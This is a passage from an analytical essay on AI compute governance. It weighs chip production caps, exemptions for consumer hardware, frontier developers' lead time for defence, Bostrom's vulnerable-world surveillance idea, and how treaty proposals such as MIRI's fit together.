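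Supporters can reply that limiting production at least stops the problem from growing. This is a good reply for accelerators, because at recent growth rates each year's sales exceed those of all earlier years combined. A complete freeze would also keep the response time from shrinking as it does in Gan's model of a pause.

Very strict limits would make hidden chips more important. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s is about 0.3% of the accelerators sold by mid-2026 and would give its owner little advantage over everyone else. If governments destroyed 99% of the known stock and allowed no more to be built, the same cluster would equal about a third of what remained. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, since a country starting again might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They decided against it because they think governments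 can track the chips and verify their use.

### Leaving consumer devices out

Sastry, Heim and their co-authors recommend, partly for moral reasons, that compute rules exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. In their summary of the paper, Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive rules could cause leaks of private data, help powerful companies capture their regulators and entrench authoritarian governments. Rules that apply only to bulk buyers of AI compute would place almost no burden on ordinary consumers.

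Supporters of much stricter regulation have also proposed focusing on AI chips. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which governments slow AI development. *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan's central element as a joint regulatory regime between the United States and China. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the fear that people would need a licence for a phone or laptop by explaining that Plan A mainly regulates AI chips. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device almost certainly does not contain one.

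Price is a poor guide to an old accelerator's capability because accelerators become cheap on the second-hand market. The essay argues that pooling hundreds of small chips works badly, but running a downloaded model may take only one chip.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge the limits of excluding small machines, citing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts protein shapes better than people can. Its training took less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A specialised model of that size could be dangerous in another field, but compute rules strict enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. A hundred of the example cards could perform 10²³ operations in about four months if their owner could link them efficiently.

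Heim and colleagues see compute rules as one tool among several, best suited to risks from a few very large models. They prefer to punish most misuse after it happens and to reserve preventive controls for harms so large that no one could compensate for them. These positions would conflict if one home computer could cause a catastrophe, because it would meet their test for preventive control and also fall under their exemption.

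Controls at other points could cover some of the gap left by unmonitored computers. Someone who designs a pathogen on a laptop still has to make it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Governments can also watch for unusual purchases of consumer hardware without supervising ordinary owners. IAPS estimates that better policy and enforcement could cut the number of consumer GPUs a stockpiler acquires to roughly a third, though this would not affect someone who needs only one.

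### Using the lead of the largest developers

If small machines will eventually become dangerous and governments leave them alone, society has to prepare for the danger. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, argues that society will get some warning because the developers with the most compute will probably discover new capabilities first. Those developers can test for dangers, warn governments and help build defences before smaller developers catch up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a related argument in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

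Pilz, Heim and Brown acknowledge that larger developers may not keep their lead in every skill. On some tasks performance reaches a ceiling, so a smaller developer can catch up completely. This could also happen with dangerous skills, because once a model gives good enough advice for a particular attack, better advice may add little.

The available time also looks short, because the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card have trailed the frontier by about 6 to 12 months. A CNAS report on AI trends describes a similar general pattern, in which rising costs limit the frontier to a few companies but capabilities spread rapidly afterwards.

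Past emergencies suggest what defenders can do in a year. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but most of the world's people waited until well into 2021 or longer for a dose. In late 2021, the developers of Log4j, a widely used software component, released a first fix for a severe flaw within weeks of learning about it. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or more.

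A lead of 6 to 12 months may be enough to invent a defence, but it is rarely enough for everyone to adopt it. Defenders might gain extra months if developers shared models with them before release. The lead is much more certain than whether developers would do this consistently or whether governments would act on the warnings.

Withholding the parameters of dangerous models could extend the time far more. Small machines could not run an equivalent model until someone could train one on them, a wait of 7.3 years in the baseline example. Adapting an existing open-weight model could shorten that wait if it is quicker than training from scratch. The plan also requires cooperation from every developer near the frontier, including the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models, and a single leak would end the delay.

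*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will, in the long run, let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, even if countries agree on verifiable restrictions. It therefore says that steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible than limiting its capabilities, but that whether and how this is possible needs more research.

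Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. They expect at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They also think attackers might get a technology first, even where defenders would eventually win. They offer no way to estimate the probability of the first claim, but the Log4j case supports the second, since a fix does not protect anyone who has not installed it.

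### Watching people instead of machines

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about technologies in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks what would happen if someone drew a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. In a large enough population, a few people would want to use one even if they would suffer greatly for it, and devastation would be almost certain unless police could reliably stop them in advance.

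A gaming card that could run a catastrophic model would be a black ball of this kind. Bostrom considers stopping the technology, changing what people want, or making preventive policing extremely effective. He illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to suspicious behaviour, and the officer can send help or the police.

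Requiring people to wear monitoring tags would avoid much of the problem with old computers. A tag records what its wearer does with any machine, including one that is offline and has no security features. Compliance might also be easier to enforce than with graphics cards, because a missing tag, unlike a hidden card, is visible in public. Still, if 1% of the world's people refused to wear tags, about 80 million would be unmonitored. A tag would also record little after its wearer starts an AI agent and leaves it to work alone.

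The case against such a surveillance system is overwhelming in ordinary conditions. Whoever controlled it could identify every dissident, journalist and political opponent, and a dictatorship that acquired it might never fall. Bostrom recognises this danger and does not recommend building the system now. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis, if true, gives people a strong reason to want better surveillance and global governance, but that they must weigh it against the reasons not to. He also warns that a system built only for emergencies would create a risk of totalitarianism even if nobody meant to switch it on.

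He suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and by showing officials only the information they need. Safeguards like these depend on institutions that a determined government could take over. The system would also have to operate in every country, including those whose governments already persecute their citizens.

The argument that extinction is worse than tyranny supports universal surveillance only if surveillance would work and nothing else could prevent extinction. Both are doubtful while defences, limits on dangerous models and controls on physical materials remain largely untried. Scher and colleagues, who fear extinction more than most, still reject monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable. The treaty they propose would create some tools that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think uncontrolled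 development is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people.

### Which proposals fit together

MIRI's draft combines limits on large-scale training, research restrictions and an exemption for small machines. The exemption is tolerable only if the research restrictions work. A permanent exemption conflicts with Yudkowsky's proposal to keep lowering the ceiling on training compute, because that ceiling would eventually reach ordinary graphics cards unless something else slowed progress in algorithms.

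Research restrictions also need not stop safety work. In Gan's example, a pause can be sustained for about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries do matching safety research that the other can verify. Gan also assumes that a trailing country learns partly from ideas that spread from the leader, so limits on publishing new capabilities could further slow the trailing country's progress.

The lead-time argument is harder to combine with a halt because it relies on the largest developers continuing to advance so that they find each danger first. If a treaty stopped them while secret research continued elsewhere, the secret researchers might be the first to discover a dangerous method. A halt that took effect before any dangerous model existed would give defenders much longer to prepare, but they would have to prepare without seeing the capability they were defending against. Defensive research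 might also need better models, which the treaty would prohibit.

A total ban on chip production would keep old chips in service for longer and make them more valuable, because owners can switch to governed chips only if someone makes them. Production caps that allow replacements avoid this, particularly if an owner has to hand in an old chip to get a new one. The same exchange could work for gaming cards, but it would require a mechanism in consumer hardware, and Buterin, Sastry and Sastry's co-authors all want to leave such hardware alone.
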